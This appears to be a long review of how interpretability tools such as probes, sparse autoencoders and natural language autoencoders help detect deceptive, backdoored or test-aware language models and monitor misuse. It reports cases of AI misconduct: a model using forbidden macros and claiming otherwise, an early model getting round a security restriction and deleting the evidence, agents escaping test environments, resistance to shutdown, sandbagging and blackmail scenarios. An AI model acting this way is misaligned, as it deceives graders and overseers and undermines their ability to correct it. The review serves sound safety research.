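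Those model organisms were built to try a third workaround, which is to train a belief into a model and then train the model to lie about it. The danger is that the model learns only to produce certain words. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of existing model organisms and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. For their own, they looked for effects outside the training data. One model had been trained to believe that the user was a woman and to hide that belief, so they asked it to translate a sentence into French and checked whether it used feminine endings. Models trained from one base model showed the intended belief about gender in 60% of such cases, and those trained from another did so in 78%.

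Detectors that had done well on prompted lies then did badly on these trained lies:

| Detector | Balanced accuracy on prompted lies | Balanced accuracy on trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe trained on answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier that uses answers to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

Part of the drop comes from badly placed thresholds, since AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75 for the probe trained on instructions. Training wasn't always the cause either, because that probe also did poorly when the researchers only prompted a model to hide the user's gender. This suggests that the probe couldn't handle this kind of lie at all.

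Hollinsworth and colleagues had much more success with seven of the same model organisms and one of their own. Their probe's AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight, and above 0.8 on two others. They removed the chain of thought first, so the probe couldn't rely on the confession in it. But a much simpler signal, the probability the model assigned to admitting the lie rather than denying it, had about the same median AUROC (0.913, versus 0.908 for the probe).

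A detector's failures can be hard to interpret. On a model that deliberately gets maths questions wrong, the team's detector had an AUROC of only 0.63. The team argues that the model may not have believed it had this goal when asked about it in the abstract, because the AUROC rose to 0.93 once the conversation contained an example of the behaviour. This is plausible, but the team had kept only denials that a chain-of-thought monitor had flagged as lies, so the explanation holds only if those labels were wrong. If researchers can always explain a miss by saying that the model didn't believe what they thought it believed, they can't measure how often the detector misses.

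For the other case, the team trained a model to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud provider and to behave normally with free-tier customers. The probe caught 94% of the model's denials to business customers, with 2% false alarms, but only 2% of its denials to free-tier users. The researchers suggest that the model adopts a different character for free users, and that this character "believes" it has no hidden goal. An auditor who had seen only the free version could get a clean result from an accurate probe and miss the hidden goal.

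Researchers could also study naturally occurring deception. When an agent edits files or spends money, they can compare its actions with its words, which gives better evidence of what it believes than two contradictory sentences do. In 2025, Smith and colleagues thought it quite possible that models did not yet deceive strategically in natural settings. There is more to study now, since Hollinsworth and colleagues cite several recent incidents in which agents escaped their test environments or tried to mislead people. But real incidents have many possible causes, and identifying the right one can take a lot of work, as the investigation of Gemini's resistance to shutdown showed. FAR.AI's sabotage tests don't provide examples of naturally occurring deception, because the agents were instructed to pursue the hidden task.

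A more natural example is the false answers that some Chinese models give to politically sensitive questions. Hollinsworth and colleagues found AUROCs of at least 0.98 on all but the smallest of six models. They used only answers that another model judged clearly truthful or clearly false, which made the task easier. Training probably produced the falsehoods, so they may be conditioned responses instead of attempts to make a particular user believe something.

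### Sleeper agents and the hope for generalisation

The remaining workaround is to train detectors on simple lies and hope that they also work on strategic ones. Machine learning methods often work beyond their training examples, and FAR.AI's results on hidden goals are a good sign. Smith and colleagues don't claim that the approach will fail, but they object that without examples of strategic deception to test a detector on, nobody could confirm that it had generalised.

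Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic used probes to catch sleeper agents, which are models trained to misbehave only when a trigger appears. These probes illustrate the problem well. Von Klinski and colleagues describe a very simple way to build this kind of probe. Researchers ask the model "Are you a helpful AI?", record the activations for the answers "yes" and "no", and subtract one from the other. They don't need any examples of the bad behaviour.

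This was impressive, but a sleeper agent may only be carrying out a conditioned reflex. It responds to its trigger whether or not there is anyone to fool. Training repeatedly links the trigger to one kind of misbehaviour, which could produce a strong, consistent signal that is easy to find. A strategic deceiver has to work out in each situation whether lying would help. It might have no such signal, particularly if its deception is tacit and no single internal variable represents it.

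When von Klinski and colleagues used the same recipe on Llama 3.3 70B playing characters who deny basic facts, the AUROC was 0.549, barely better than chance. This shows that a probe's success at catching one kind of bad behaviour is weak evidence that it will catch another, even when both involve a model departing from its usual honest character. The probe might still catch strategic deception, since a model playing a flat-earther isn't a strategic deceiver either.

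### Testing against a red team

How much these problems matter depends on what developers want to claim. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak hope, that lie detectors will be one useful tool among many, from a strong hope, that they will support confident claims about what a model believes. An example of such a claim is "there is less than a 5% probability that this model believes it has a goal of escaping its developers' control". For the weak hope, researchers can test whether a detector helps them find models that pursue a hidden goal, and it doesn't matter much whether the detector responds to lying or to something correlated with it. Cooney and colleagues consider the strong hope far out of reach for current methods.

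One proposal is to hold contests in which a red team builds models that lie and a blue team tries to catch them. The red team could train its models directly against the detector, which none of the experiments above did. This would show more realistically how a detector might fail, though a red team has much less computing power than a company training a frontier model. A capable model might also recognise the contest and make its lies easy to detect, saving subtler ones for deployment.

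To win a point, the red team has to prove that its model believed the opposite of what it said. That proof is itself a kind of lie detection, so the contest can include only lies that some existing method can reveal in at least one setting. Even if a detector caught all of them, the result wouldn't show how well it would catch other lies.

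## What access to internals has added beyond simpler methods

Deception detectors are hard to judge because nobody can supply confirmed examples of strategic deception. Other uses of interpretability are easier to judge because researchers can check whether a simpler method would have led to the same conclusion. Another language model can often apply the simpler method, so that method becomes a stronger baseline as language models improve.

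### How much Claude Sonnet 4.5's recognition of tests mattered

The rise in Claude Sonnet 4.5's measured misalignment from 0% to roughly 8% is probably the best-known case in which access to internals changed how a test was interpreted, though the full results are less dramatic. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes 100 artificial scenarios, called honeypots, that gave the model a chance to misbehave, such as by deleting records that incriminated it. Sonnet 4.5 behaved well in all of them, but more than 80% of the time it remarked that the situation looked like a test.

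Anthropic could therefore see from the answers alone that the model recognised the tests. It used the model's internals to estimate what the model would have done otherwise:

1. The researchers collected 14 directions in the activations that might represent recognition of a test. Ten were sparse autoencoder features, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content". They made the other four by subtracting the activations for one prompt from those for another. For example, one prompt described an AI undergoing testing and the other described an AI having a conversation.
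2. They subtracted one direction at a time from the activations at every token, while the model worked through the scenarios.
3. They counted the misaligned actions and compared the results with those from ten random sparse autoencoder features of the same strength.

All 14 directions made the model mention testing less often. Most produced misaligned actions in 0% to 5% of the scenarios, and the most effective reached 8–9%. The random features produced no misaligned actions. The 8% figure is therefore close to the highest of 14 results, and the highest of several results tends to overstate the effect. Eight misaligned responses out of 100 would also be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 4% to 15%.

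The effect also depended heavily on the test. In 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, Sonnet 4.5 always said it was in a test, and steering raised its misaligned actions from none to one or a few. In a test about financial crimes, steering produced no misaligned actions. The previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved in about 11% of the honeypots and over 40% of the sabotage scenarios without steering. Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4.5 was better aligned than its predecessor and that recognising tests accounted for only part of the improvement. That conclusion seems fair, although steering may not have removed all of the model's awareness of being tested.

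Steering might also have caused misbehaviour in some other way. In one scenario the steered model deleted incriminating files without written deliberation, which was unusual for misbehaviour in these scenarios. Anthropic thought the steering might have made it take every available action without considering the ethics, or impaired its reasoning. The random features are good evidence that not every disturbance of this size causes misbehaviour, but the steered direction could still mix recognition of tests with something to do with ethics.

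The researchers therefore also looked for the effect without steering. They took 1,000 responses from an earlier version of the model and checked whether four of the features predicted which responses would be misaligned. Among responses that didn't mention a test, the features did slightly better than chance. So recognition probably affects the model's natural behaviour, but these features explain little of the variation.

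Anthropic released the model anyway, judging it very likely to be one of the most trustworthy systems yet released, but the audit led it to call for more realistic tests and to recommend that audits of internals become standard before release. It took a more drastic step with a different model, Claude Haiku 4.5. According to a system card passage that Simon Willison quotes on his blog, Anthropic did not report full results for a set of misalignment tests because the model so often said it was being tested. Anthropic didn't need internals to see that those tests were untrustworthy, but steering helped with the harder job of estimating how much misbehaviour such tests might miss.

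More realistic tests are the obvious alternative to steering. Google DeepMind expects them to help for a while, but thinks models will probably learn to recognize them as tests. Steering can also fail, but for different reasons, so it makes sense for developers to use both.

### Why sparse autoencoders still found things

Google DeepMind's team found that sparse autoencoders largely failed to produce the better probes it had expected. A probe that combines only a few features was supposed to ignore incidental cues in its training data and keep working on unfamiliar text. Part of the reason it didn't is probably that the autoencoder loses some of the information in the activations, which an ordinary probe can still use. Sparse autoencoders also did poorly at making models forget things. In a partial exception, Nguyen and colleagues found that the features seemed to give better classifiers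 for detecting personal information, though not when the text was all in English.

Sparse autoencoders are more useful when nobody knows what to look for. During the Sonnet 4.5 audit, Anthropic compared an early version of the model with the final one and ranked the features by how much their activity had changed. On the misalignment tests, the features that had become more active included ones for suspicious content, fiction and machine-generated text. The researchers didn't have to guess beforehand that training had made the model more suspicious. The features that had become less active included one for harmful, mystical-sounding AI characters and another for attempts to make a model act misaligned. This is mild evidence that the model's behaviour had also improved for better reasons than suspicion.

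Sparse autoencoders lost most of their advantage once researchers knew they wanted to suppress a model's recognition that it was being tested. In Google DeepMind's assessment, sparse autoencoder features worked no better than directions from simpler steering methods.

Sparse autoencoders can also help people search large amounts of text. Google DeepMind describes work by Jiang and colleagues, who collected answers from several frontier models, ran open models on those answers, and compared the resulting features. They found that xAI's Grok 4 was unusually cautious, even though they had no access to its internals. Simpler methods can also find surprises. Google DeepMind had language models read transcripts from the training of Gemini 3 Pro, and these readers found strange displays of emotion and cases in which Gemini recognised a test. Sparse autoencoders are most useful when a reader wouldn't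 know what to flag.

### Finding a hidden objective

An auditor searching for a hidden objective doesn't know in advance what it is. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to have one, then asked four teams to investigate without telling them what it was. Three teams could study the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model questions, and it failed. This doesn't show that the three teams succeeded because they had access to internals, since they also had the training data.

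In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) repeated the audit with AI agents as the investigators. The agents investigated a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 whose training data included invented documents about a fictional Oxford study that listed 52 biases of reward models. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal this. To succeed, an agent had to discover that the model knew it was exploiting biases, not just list a few of its odd habits.

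Sparse autoencoders' success at this task can be less impressive than it appears. In earlier work with agents, Bricken and colleagues found that a sparse autoencoder helped only if its own training data included the invented documents. It may have worked mainly as a complicated way to search for the incriminating text. Someone auditing a real model may not have such text or even know that it exists.

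Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their tools only on generic text. They used a sparse autoencoder and one of Anthropic's natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which work as follows:

1. A verbaliser, which starts as a copy of the model under study, receives an activation *h* and writes a description *z*.
2. A reconstructor, which starts as a shortened copy of the same model, reads only *z* and estimates the activation as *ĥ*.
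3. Training adjusts both to make the squared error ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² as small as possible. The verbaliser therefore learns to write descriptions that carry information about *h*.

The team scores an NLA by

1 − (average squared error) / (variance of the activations),

which is 0 if the descriptions are no better than guessing the average activation every time and 1 if the reconstruction is perfect. The team's NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

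This training doesn't reward descriptions for being true, or even readable, so the two networks could develop a private code. To check for one, the team reworded the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 then investigated the Haiku model. It could always talk to the model, and the team varied its other tools.

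| Access to training data | With the sparse autoencoder | With the NLA |
|---|---|---|
| None | No reliable improvement | Agents could find the root cause |
| All of it | No reliable improvement | Agents succeeded more often than with search alone |
| Only the early data, including the invented documents | No reliable improvement | No benefit, because searching the data already worked well |

In a typical success without training data, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, then read NLA descriptions that linked this to known biases of reward models. This is impressive because an auditor without the training data can't search it for documents about reward models. When the agent did have the data, a plain search worked better. Agents even did better with only the early training data than with all of it, because they expected misalignment to come from later training and searched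 that data first.

Several features of the experiment made the task easier than a real audit. The team trained its tools on a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier researchers had already found a feature for reward-model biases. The output of NLAs at a later layer included individual biases but not the idea that connected them, so a real auditor might have to try many layers. The team also adapted its grading rules to give more credit to evidence from internals, after finding that earlier rules undervalued it. That is defensible, but it favours tools that read internals. And since the verbaliser starts as a copy of the suspect model, it contains the same information about the invented study. Its output may sometimes come from that information instead of from the activation. Either could help an auditor, but only information from the activation shows what the model was representing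 at that moment.

Black-box methods also compete well with methods that use internals for finding secrets. Google DeepMind's team was pleasantly surprised to find that prefill attacks were the best available method for eliciting secret knowledge from some test models. Natural language autoencoders came later, so this ranking may have changed.

Newer work has tested NLAs on models trained to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. A company may audit many fine-tuned versions of a model, and training a new verbaliser for each could cost more than the audit. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied verbalisers from four base models, unchanged, to twelve secret-keeping versions. The secret word appeared in the descriptions at 14% to 27% of the positions in the text. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*,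 Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) first subtracted the original model's activations from those of the secret-keeping version, so that what remained came from the extra training, and they recovered the word for most of the models they tested. Both results are encouraging for finding out what training has changed, although a good guesser might also work out some of the words from the hints.

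### What NLAs contributed to audits in 2026

Anthropic has used NLAs in several audits of its own models. The most practical result concerned early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one case, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the NLA descriptions referred to Russian long before the model wrote any, and before the prompt contained any plausible reason for it. This led them to suspect that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a response mistakenly left in the original language. They later found such examples, which developers could correct.

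In another case, researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 instead of 491. Opus 4.6 used the tool but reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the discrepancy, which might have looked like concealment. The NLA descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer while reading the question and relied on that instead of the tool. They referred to deception only at the token where the model gave its answer. The team concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive anyone. Separately, tracing the influence of sparse autoencoder features also showed that the earlier calculation had outweighed the tool's result.

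The findings about Claude Mythos Preview are more worrying. During training, the model had instructions to complete a task without macros (stored sequences of commands). It used one anyway and added a line to its program claiming that it hadn't. NLA descriptions portrayed this line as a trick to mislead a grader, although the model had written nothing about one. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) describes a separate incident in which an early version of the same model got around a security restriction and then removed the evidence. NLA descriptions portrayed this as an attempt to avoid detection. The paper also reports that researchers used NLAs during the training of Claude Opus 4.8 to find cases in which the model seemed to be thinking about a grader that neither the prompt nor its answer mentioned.

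In both Mythos Preview cases, the suspicious action was visible without access to internals, and a false statement in a program is already a good reason to investigate. The NLA added evidence about motive, which could affect whether developers treat the action as a careless error or as a sign of something worse. But claims about motive are the hardest to check. In a comparison with pretraining-like text, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that NLAs make false statements about their input at a substantial rate. Their claims are more reliable when they concern broad themes rather than details, and when they recur at several tokens. Nobody knows whether these findings hold for claims about what a model was thinking.

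NLAs are also too expensive to run on every token of a long transcript. Bazzani and Mossing tried averaging the activations over many tokens before describing them. This helped them notice when a small model had invented information over a long passage, but it made secret words harder to find because those tended to appear strongly in only a few places. An auditor who averages to save money may therefore miss a brief thought.

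### Explaining everyday behaviour

An explanation of a model's behaviour should help people predict what the model will do when circumstances change. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) used this idea to test interpretability tools on behaviour that nobody had planted. First, an AI agent looked for odd responses, mostly to real users' prompts, and explained them by experiment. For example, Google's Gemma 3 27B misread a short function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the two inputs *a* and *b*, only 1 of 30 responses contained the error, so the original names had caused it. An investigation like this costs about one or two dollars.

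The researchers then gave a second agent a transcript and a proposed change to the prompt, and asked how likely the change was to alter the behaviour. They counted a change as effective if it moved the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as ineffective if it moved the rate by no more than 15. Some agents saw only the transcript, while others could also use a sparse autoencoder, an NLA or an activation oracle, which is a model trained to answer questions about activations.

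None of the tools improved the predictions. The result was the same with three families of models making the predictions, and again after Claude Fable 5 spent a night trying to improve how the agents used the tools. The agents didn't simply ignore the tools' output. Descriptions sometimes revealed something useful, but at other times they missed the cause or were misleading, which offset the successes.

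The descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. An NLA's descriptions explicitly stated the causal link for only 0.6% of the changes that altered behaviour. This helps explain why the same tools do well at finding planted goals. A model with a planted goal may represent reward models while it writes a recipe, which stands out because nothing in the prompt is about them. In everyday misbehaviour, the cause is often in the prompt, where the agent can already see it.

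Bazzani and Mossing gave a small model, Qwen3-8B, multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint and tested whether NLA descriptions could show that the hint had caused a wrong answer. Neither longer training nor a better NLA design improved the results much. Activations may contain little information about what the model would have done without the hint, in which case better descriptions won't help.

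These results don't count against steering, because Karvonen and colleagues allowed the agents only to read activations. They excluded interventions because an agent that could change the model would come close to running the experiment it was supposed to predict. Anyone who can change the prompt and run the model again should do that first, as Google DeepMind did when it studied Gemini's resistance to shutdown. Internals are more valuable when no clean experiment exists, such as when an investigator wants to know whether a model's unspoken suspicion that it was being tested changed its decision. But the tools failed in cases where researchers could check the answer, which is a bad sign for such uses.

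People who use NLAs often defend them as a source of hypotheses for other methods to test. Karvonen and colleagues are sceptical of this too. In four published cases, including the answers in Russian and the rigged calculator, they found that Claude Opus could guess each cause from a description of the behaviour alone. This makes the cases less impressive, although it is easier to recognise a correct guess once someone has found the cause. The NLA gave Anthropic a reason to look for one particular fault in a huge amount of training data. A fairer test would give one group of investigators the NLA and another a language model's guesses, then measure how long each group took to find the fault.

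The best simple method also depends on which model reads the text. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to judge when a book was written, how old a blogger was, and what an essay writer's native language was. For almost all of 32 wordings of the request, it was more accurate when it read NLA descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text itself. The NLA had brought out knowledge that the model couldn't otherwise report. The much stronger Claude Opus 4.8, though, did far better from the text alone. When investigating a small model, it may therefore be best to have a stronger model read the text, but this isn't possible when the model under investigation is the most capable one available.

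These experiments also show that better reconstruction does not always make an NLA more useful. Results on all of Bazzani and Mossing's tests improved during the first 100 rounds of NLA training. After that, the NLA kept getting better at reconstructing activations but became worse at identifying the period of a book and at revealing the method the model had used to solve a maths problem. A similar method by Chalnev shows the same gap between reconstruction and usefulness. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), its descriptions could pick out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but ordinary linear probes were better at classifying the same activations. Researchers who judged these tools by reconstruction alone would repeat the mistake that Google DeepMind's team made with sparse autoencoders.

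### Monitoring for misuse at low cost

A misuse monitor only has to catch things a careful reader would notice. A capable language model can read a conversation and judge whether someone is asking for help with a weapon, but running it on every conversation is expensive. Probes are far cheaper, and Google DeepMind credits Cunningham and colleagues with showing that probes work well for detecting misuse of frontier models.

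The savings are largest when a probe selects which conversations the expensive monitor reads. To use invented numbers, suppose a service has ten million conversations a day and the monitor costs one cent per conversation. Reading all of them would cost $100,000 a day. If the probe passes on only the most suspicious 1%, the cost falls to $1,000. But the expensive monitor can't catch anything the probe misses. If the probe catches 95% of misuse and the monitor recognises 90% of what it receives, together they catch 85.5%, compared with 90% for the monitor alone. A developer might accept that loss, or spend some of the savings on lowering the probe's threshold so that the monitor reads more conversations.

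Google DeepMind thinks probes can still improve considerably. Long texts can cause serious problems for them, probably because a few dangerous sentences have little effect on an average over thousands of tokens. Probes do much better when they learn which tokens to attend to. Careful training data also helps, as Obeso and colleagues showed with a dataset built specifically for detecting invented facts.

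Misuse monitoring has the simplest connection to a decision of any use in this section, because the probe determines which conversations get a closer look. Developers can measure how much misuse it catches and how much money it saves, because they can write realistic examples of misuse and label them with reasonable confidence.

### Reading the chain of thought instead

For most of the other questions, the main alternative to studying internals is reading the model's own written reasoning. This requires no special tools, and the reasoning covers long stretches of work, whereas an activation captures a single moment. Google DeepMind describes chain-of-thought monitoring as surprisingly helpful and faithful, especially on the most complex tasks, where a model most needs to write down its steps. An investigator should therefore start with the written reasoning.

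Access to internals is most useful when the model's output omits something relevant. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model learns that an engineer plans to replace it and that he is having an affair, so it could blackmail him. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues show a transcript in which Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail him and never suggested that the situation might be a test, but the NLA descriptions of its internals referred to a constructed scenario designed to manipulate it.

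They then measured this more systematically on 16 sets of tests. For each transcript, they used the NLA to describe the activations at 50 random tokens and counted the model as aware of the test if at least one description indicated this. This method found awareness in more than 5% of transcripts on ten of the 16 sets. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test in writing. In ordinary coding sessions, the NLA flagged 2 of 50 transcripts, and both were about designing tests. This suggests false alarms are fairly rare, although 50 transcripts are too few to measure the rate precisely.

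The researchers can't check these figures against what the model believed, so they changed things that ought to affect its belief. Steering the model towards or away from recognising tests moved the NLA's measure in the expected direction. So did rewriting test questions as more natural requests, although some of those differences were small enough to be due to chance. The measure is probably good for comparing two versions of a test, which could help developers write more realistic ones. But a reading of 20% doesn't mean the model thinks there is a 20% chance it is being tested.

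On the blackmail test as a whole, the model's written reasoning revealed more awareness of being tested than the NLA did. The model's remarks about testing took up only a small part of each long response, so a random sample of 50 tokens could easily miss them. Even the NLA's descriptions of tokens right next to those remarks didn't mention a test. Someone who replaced text monitoring with an NLA would therefore have missed evidence in the model's written reasoning.

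Developers could also ask the model afterwards whether it had been in a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think this might work, but they give two reasons to prefer the NLA. The question could make the model notice clues it had missed while answering, and a deceptive model might lie. Both reasons are plausible, but a direct comparison would still be worth making because asking a follow-up question takes far less compute than training an NLA.

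Models can leave other things unsaid besides a suspicion that they are being tested. In one experiment, the researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The NLA descriptions showed that it had noticed the reward. The researchers then edited the descriptions to say that even numbers would be penalised, turned the difference into a steering direction, and applied it at a single token. The model gave odd numbers much more often. This is better evidence than a description alone because it shows that what the NLA described had some effect on the answer. However, the formula was in the prompt, so a person could have found the cause by deleting the formula.

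Access to internals doesn't always help when a model's written reasoning fails to explain its behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues also investigated models that reason before answering, and found many behaviours whose causes were hard to predict even from the written reasoning, which was sometimes misleading. The interpretability tools didn't improve predictions in these cases either. The researchers still found the causes by changing the prompt and running the model again.

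The case for internals will become stronger if written reasoning becomes less informative. OpenAI has already found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's, and Google DeepMind expects that developers may eventually move to models that reason in vectors instead of words. Researchers would then need to translate the chain of thought to read it, which is close to what an NLA does. They would also have to show that the translation is accurate, and it would help to do so while there is still readable text to check it against.

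### Simple methods and internals compared

Each row lists the simple method an investigator should probably try first. The last column describes what access to internals has contributed beyond that method.

| Safety question | Best simple method | What internals added |
|---|---|---|
| Is the model deceiving us? | Read its reasoning, question it, and compare its words with its actions | Detection of many lies that researchers instructed or trained models to tell, but no tested detector of strategic deception |
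| Why did it take this harmful action? | Read its reasoning, then change the prompt and run it again | Clues to motive and, in one case, to faulty training data, but no better predictions in Karvonen and colleagues' tests |
| What goal or knowledge is it hiding? | Search the training data, or use prefill attacks if the data isn't available | Discovery of a planted objective without access to the training data |
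| Does it know it is being tested? | Read what it writes, or ask it afterwards | Signs of unspoken recognition, and an estimate of how recognition affects behaviour |
| Is it underperforming on purpose? | Fine-tune it on some correct answers and test it again | Detection by a probe when researchers had told the model to underperform |
| Is it being misused? | Have a language model read each conversation | A much cheaper first check |
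| What did a training method change? | Compare answers from before and after | A list of changed features that nobody had to specify beforehand |
| Is it aligned overall? | Test it in many realistic situations | Reasons to distrust a good test result, but no proof of alignment |

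## Criteria for judging interpretability research against a safety goal

An interpretability method can beat every simpler method at a task and still not affect any safety decision. Orgad and colleagues therefore want the field to judge research by its actionability, the extent to which a finding enables a decision or intervention outside interpretability research. A decision counts only if people would not have made it without the finding.

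This is a demanding condition. Orgad and colleagues list Anthropic's study of Claude Sonnet 4.5's internals among the field's successes, but Anthropic released the model anyway.

### Actionability and its two dimensions

Orgad and colleagues rate research on two scales, concreteness and validation. Concreteness is how precisely the researchers specify an action. A remark that a finding "could inform safety research" is near the bottom of this scale, and instructions detailed enough to carry out are at the top. Validation is how much evidence there is that the action has useful effects outside interpretability.

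Exploratory work often scores low on both scales. In 2021, for example, Geva and colleagues described a language model's MLP layers as a kind of memory, in which patterns in the text act as keys that retrieve stored information. They didn't recommend a specific action, but the idea helped inspire ROME and other methods for editing a model's stored facts. Orgad and colleagues rate these methods highly on both scales. Other proposals are concrete but untested, such as certain methods for checking whether a scientific model's predictions deserve trust.

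One weakness of the framework is that an action can score highly on validation even when part of the reasoning behind it is wrong. ROME's edits work, for example, but Hase and colleagues found that tracing where a model stores a fact barely helps to choose which layer to edit.

Orgad and colleagues offer researchers a checklist:

1. Choose a specific problem that the work should eventually help to solve.
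2. Identify who would use the findings, such as developers, doctors or policymakers.
3. State which decisions or interventions the findings make possible.
4. Carry out the proposed action where possible, and measure what it does.
5. Use realistic settings, including large models and data that nobody invented for the experiment.
6. Check that the result beats standard methods such as prompting and fine-tuning, holds in other settings, leaves unrelated abilities intact, and gives its audience explanations they can use.

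The right measure of success depends on how the research will be used. If researchers claim that a neuron controls whether a model writes positive or negative reviews, changing that neuron should alter the tone without changing the facts. If they claim that an explanation helps doctors, they have to test doctors with and without it, because earlier studies suggest that explanations don't reliably improve people's decisions. An explanation can also be accurate but incomprehensible to the person who needs it. For example, a developer who learns only that layers 7 and 9 interact still doesn't know what to fix.

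For policy, Orgad and colleagues would measure whether interpretability makes oversight cheaper than blunt measures such as pausing deployment. This measure could mislead regulators who looked only at cost. A cheap audit that misses a dangerous mechanism is worse than a pause, so an audit's error rate matters at least as much as its price.

### Why few findings lead to action

Part of the problem is that researchers can publish a new method without showing that it is useful, while reviewers may dismiss a practical demonstration as mere engineering. Interpretability also has no agreed set of standard tests that become harder over time. Other areas of machine learning have had such tests, as when image recognition moved from handwritten digits to photographs.

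Orgad and colleagues support this diagnosis with a figure from a workshop on actionable interpretability that several of them helped organise at ICML 2025, a major machine learning conference. For 21.8% of the submitted papers, at least one reviewer explicitly described the work as insufficiently actionable.

The figure is hard to generalise from. People submitting to a workshop on this subject had a reason to emphasise practical uses, so the problem could be more common elsewhere. But a paper counted if just one reviewer made the criticism. If three reviewers read each paper and each independently criticised 8% of them, about 22% of papers would receive at least one criticism (1 − 0.92³). Orgad and colleagues also cite Mosbach and colleagues, who studied how other researchers use interpretability papers. Most citations credited the papers with ideas rather than with changes to training,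 architecture or evaluation. This is probably better evidence, since it concerns what people did with the research.

Many experiments use small models and single-token prediction tasks, so the findings may not transfer to a model that writes long answers. Even a useful method may require specialised software and detailed knowledge of model internals. Most methods also need access to a model's weights or activations, which companies rarely give outsiders for their most powerful models, the ones that cause the most concern.

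### Casper's earlier criticism

Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher whom Orgad and colleagues cite, made a similar criticism of how the field evaluates its methods in 2023. He looked at all four papers accepted at NeurIPS 2021, another major AI conference, with "interpretability" in their titles, and thought none of them tested its method in a way an engineer would find convincing. In one, the researchers claimed their method was "obviously" better at highlighting the important parts of an image, and offered example images as evidence. Four papers are too few to measure how common the problem was, but Casper also criticised his own earlier work for using weak substitutes for usefulness.

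Casper illustrated his standard with an imagined neuron in an image classifier. A researcher generates a picture that strongly activates the neuron, sees something like a dog in it, and labels the neuron "dog". The label is only a hypothesis. It becomes more plausible if the neuron responds more to photographs of dogs than to other photographs, but the neuron could still be doing something more complicated. He would be impressed if removing the neuron stopped the network from recognising dogs, even in unfamiliar kinds of pictures, without affecting anything else.

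More generally, he wanted researchers to show that their tools help people predict how a model will behave on unfamiliar inputs, control the model by editing it, or replace it with a simpler system that does the same job. He also wanted shared measures, because researchers who design their own test can choose one that makes their method look good. He wanted tools to work well on average or in the worst case, whereas published examples often show the best case.

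Casper and colleagues built a benchmark by planting 12 trojans, which are hidden triggers that cause wrong answers, in an image classifier. They then tested whether nine interpretability tools helped people identify the triggers in a multiple-choice test. Even with the better tools, people identified the triggers less than half the time on average, and they did best with all nine tools together. The task resembles a real safety problem because a trigger may not appear in any dataset the auditor has.

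### Which of these demands MIB meets

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced a shared benchmark for mechanistic interpretability. It has one competition for finding circuits and another for finding where a model represents a given concept. Participants can develop methods on public data, but the organisers score those methods on a private test set.

For circuits, the score starts from

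*f* = (*m*(circuit) − *m*(nothing)) / (*m*(whole model) − *m*(nothing)),

where *m* measures how strongly the model prefers one answer to another, and "nothing" means that the organisers have replaced every component's activation. A value of 1 means that the circuit reproduces the whole model's preference. Mueller and colleagues calculate *f* at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them, and use the area between the resulting curve and 1 as a measure of error. This prevents researchers from reporting only the size at which their method does best. On the task of completing a sentence with the right name, random circuits in Llama 3.1 8B had an error of 0.74, while the best methods had an error of 0.01.

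Participants specify where a model represents a concept, such as the position of the correct option in a multiple-choice question. The organisers then copy that part of the activations from one question to another and check whether the answer changes as predicted. In Google's Gemma 2 2B, this worked 51% of the time on average with sparse autoencoder features, 63% with neurons, and 77% with a method that searches directly for a known concept. Across the benchmark, sparse autoencoder features were generally no better than neurons.

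| What Casper wanted | What MIB provides |
|---|---|
| Shared measures | Yes: fixed data, private tests and public leaderboards |
| Evidence beyond intuition | Yes: every score involves changing activations and measuring the effect |
| Comparison with simple methods | Partly: random circuits and ordinary neurons, but no prompting or fine-tuning |
| Predictions about unfamiliar inputs | Slightly: the private name task uses new names and objects |
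| Less reliance on human labour | Partly: algorithms find the circuits, but people propose the concepts |
| Methods that work at scale | Partly: the largest model has eight billion parameters |
| A task of practical value | No: the tasks are names, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions |

MIB therefore meets Casper's demands for consistent measurement much better than his demand for usefulness. Mueller and colleagues want to identify the methods that are best in general, "regardless of downstream application". This aim is reasonable for a benchmark of methods, but a high score is weak evidence that a method would help anyone catch a deceptive model. In the concept competition, they also exclude every question that the model gets wrong. Safety researchers mostly want to explain failures, so they would need the excluded cases.

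The benchmark has encouraged progress on its own measures. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods was particularly effective for finding circuits, which fits Casper's advice to use tools together. Methods that can search for nonlinear patterns substantially improved the results on concepts.

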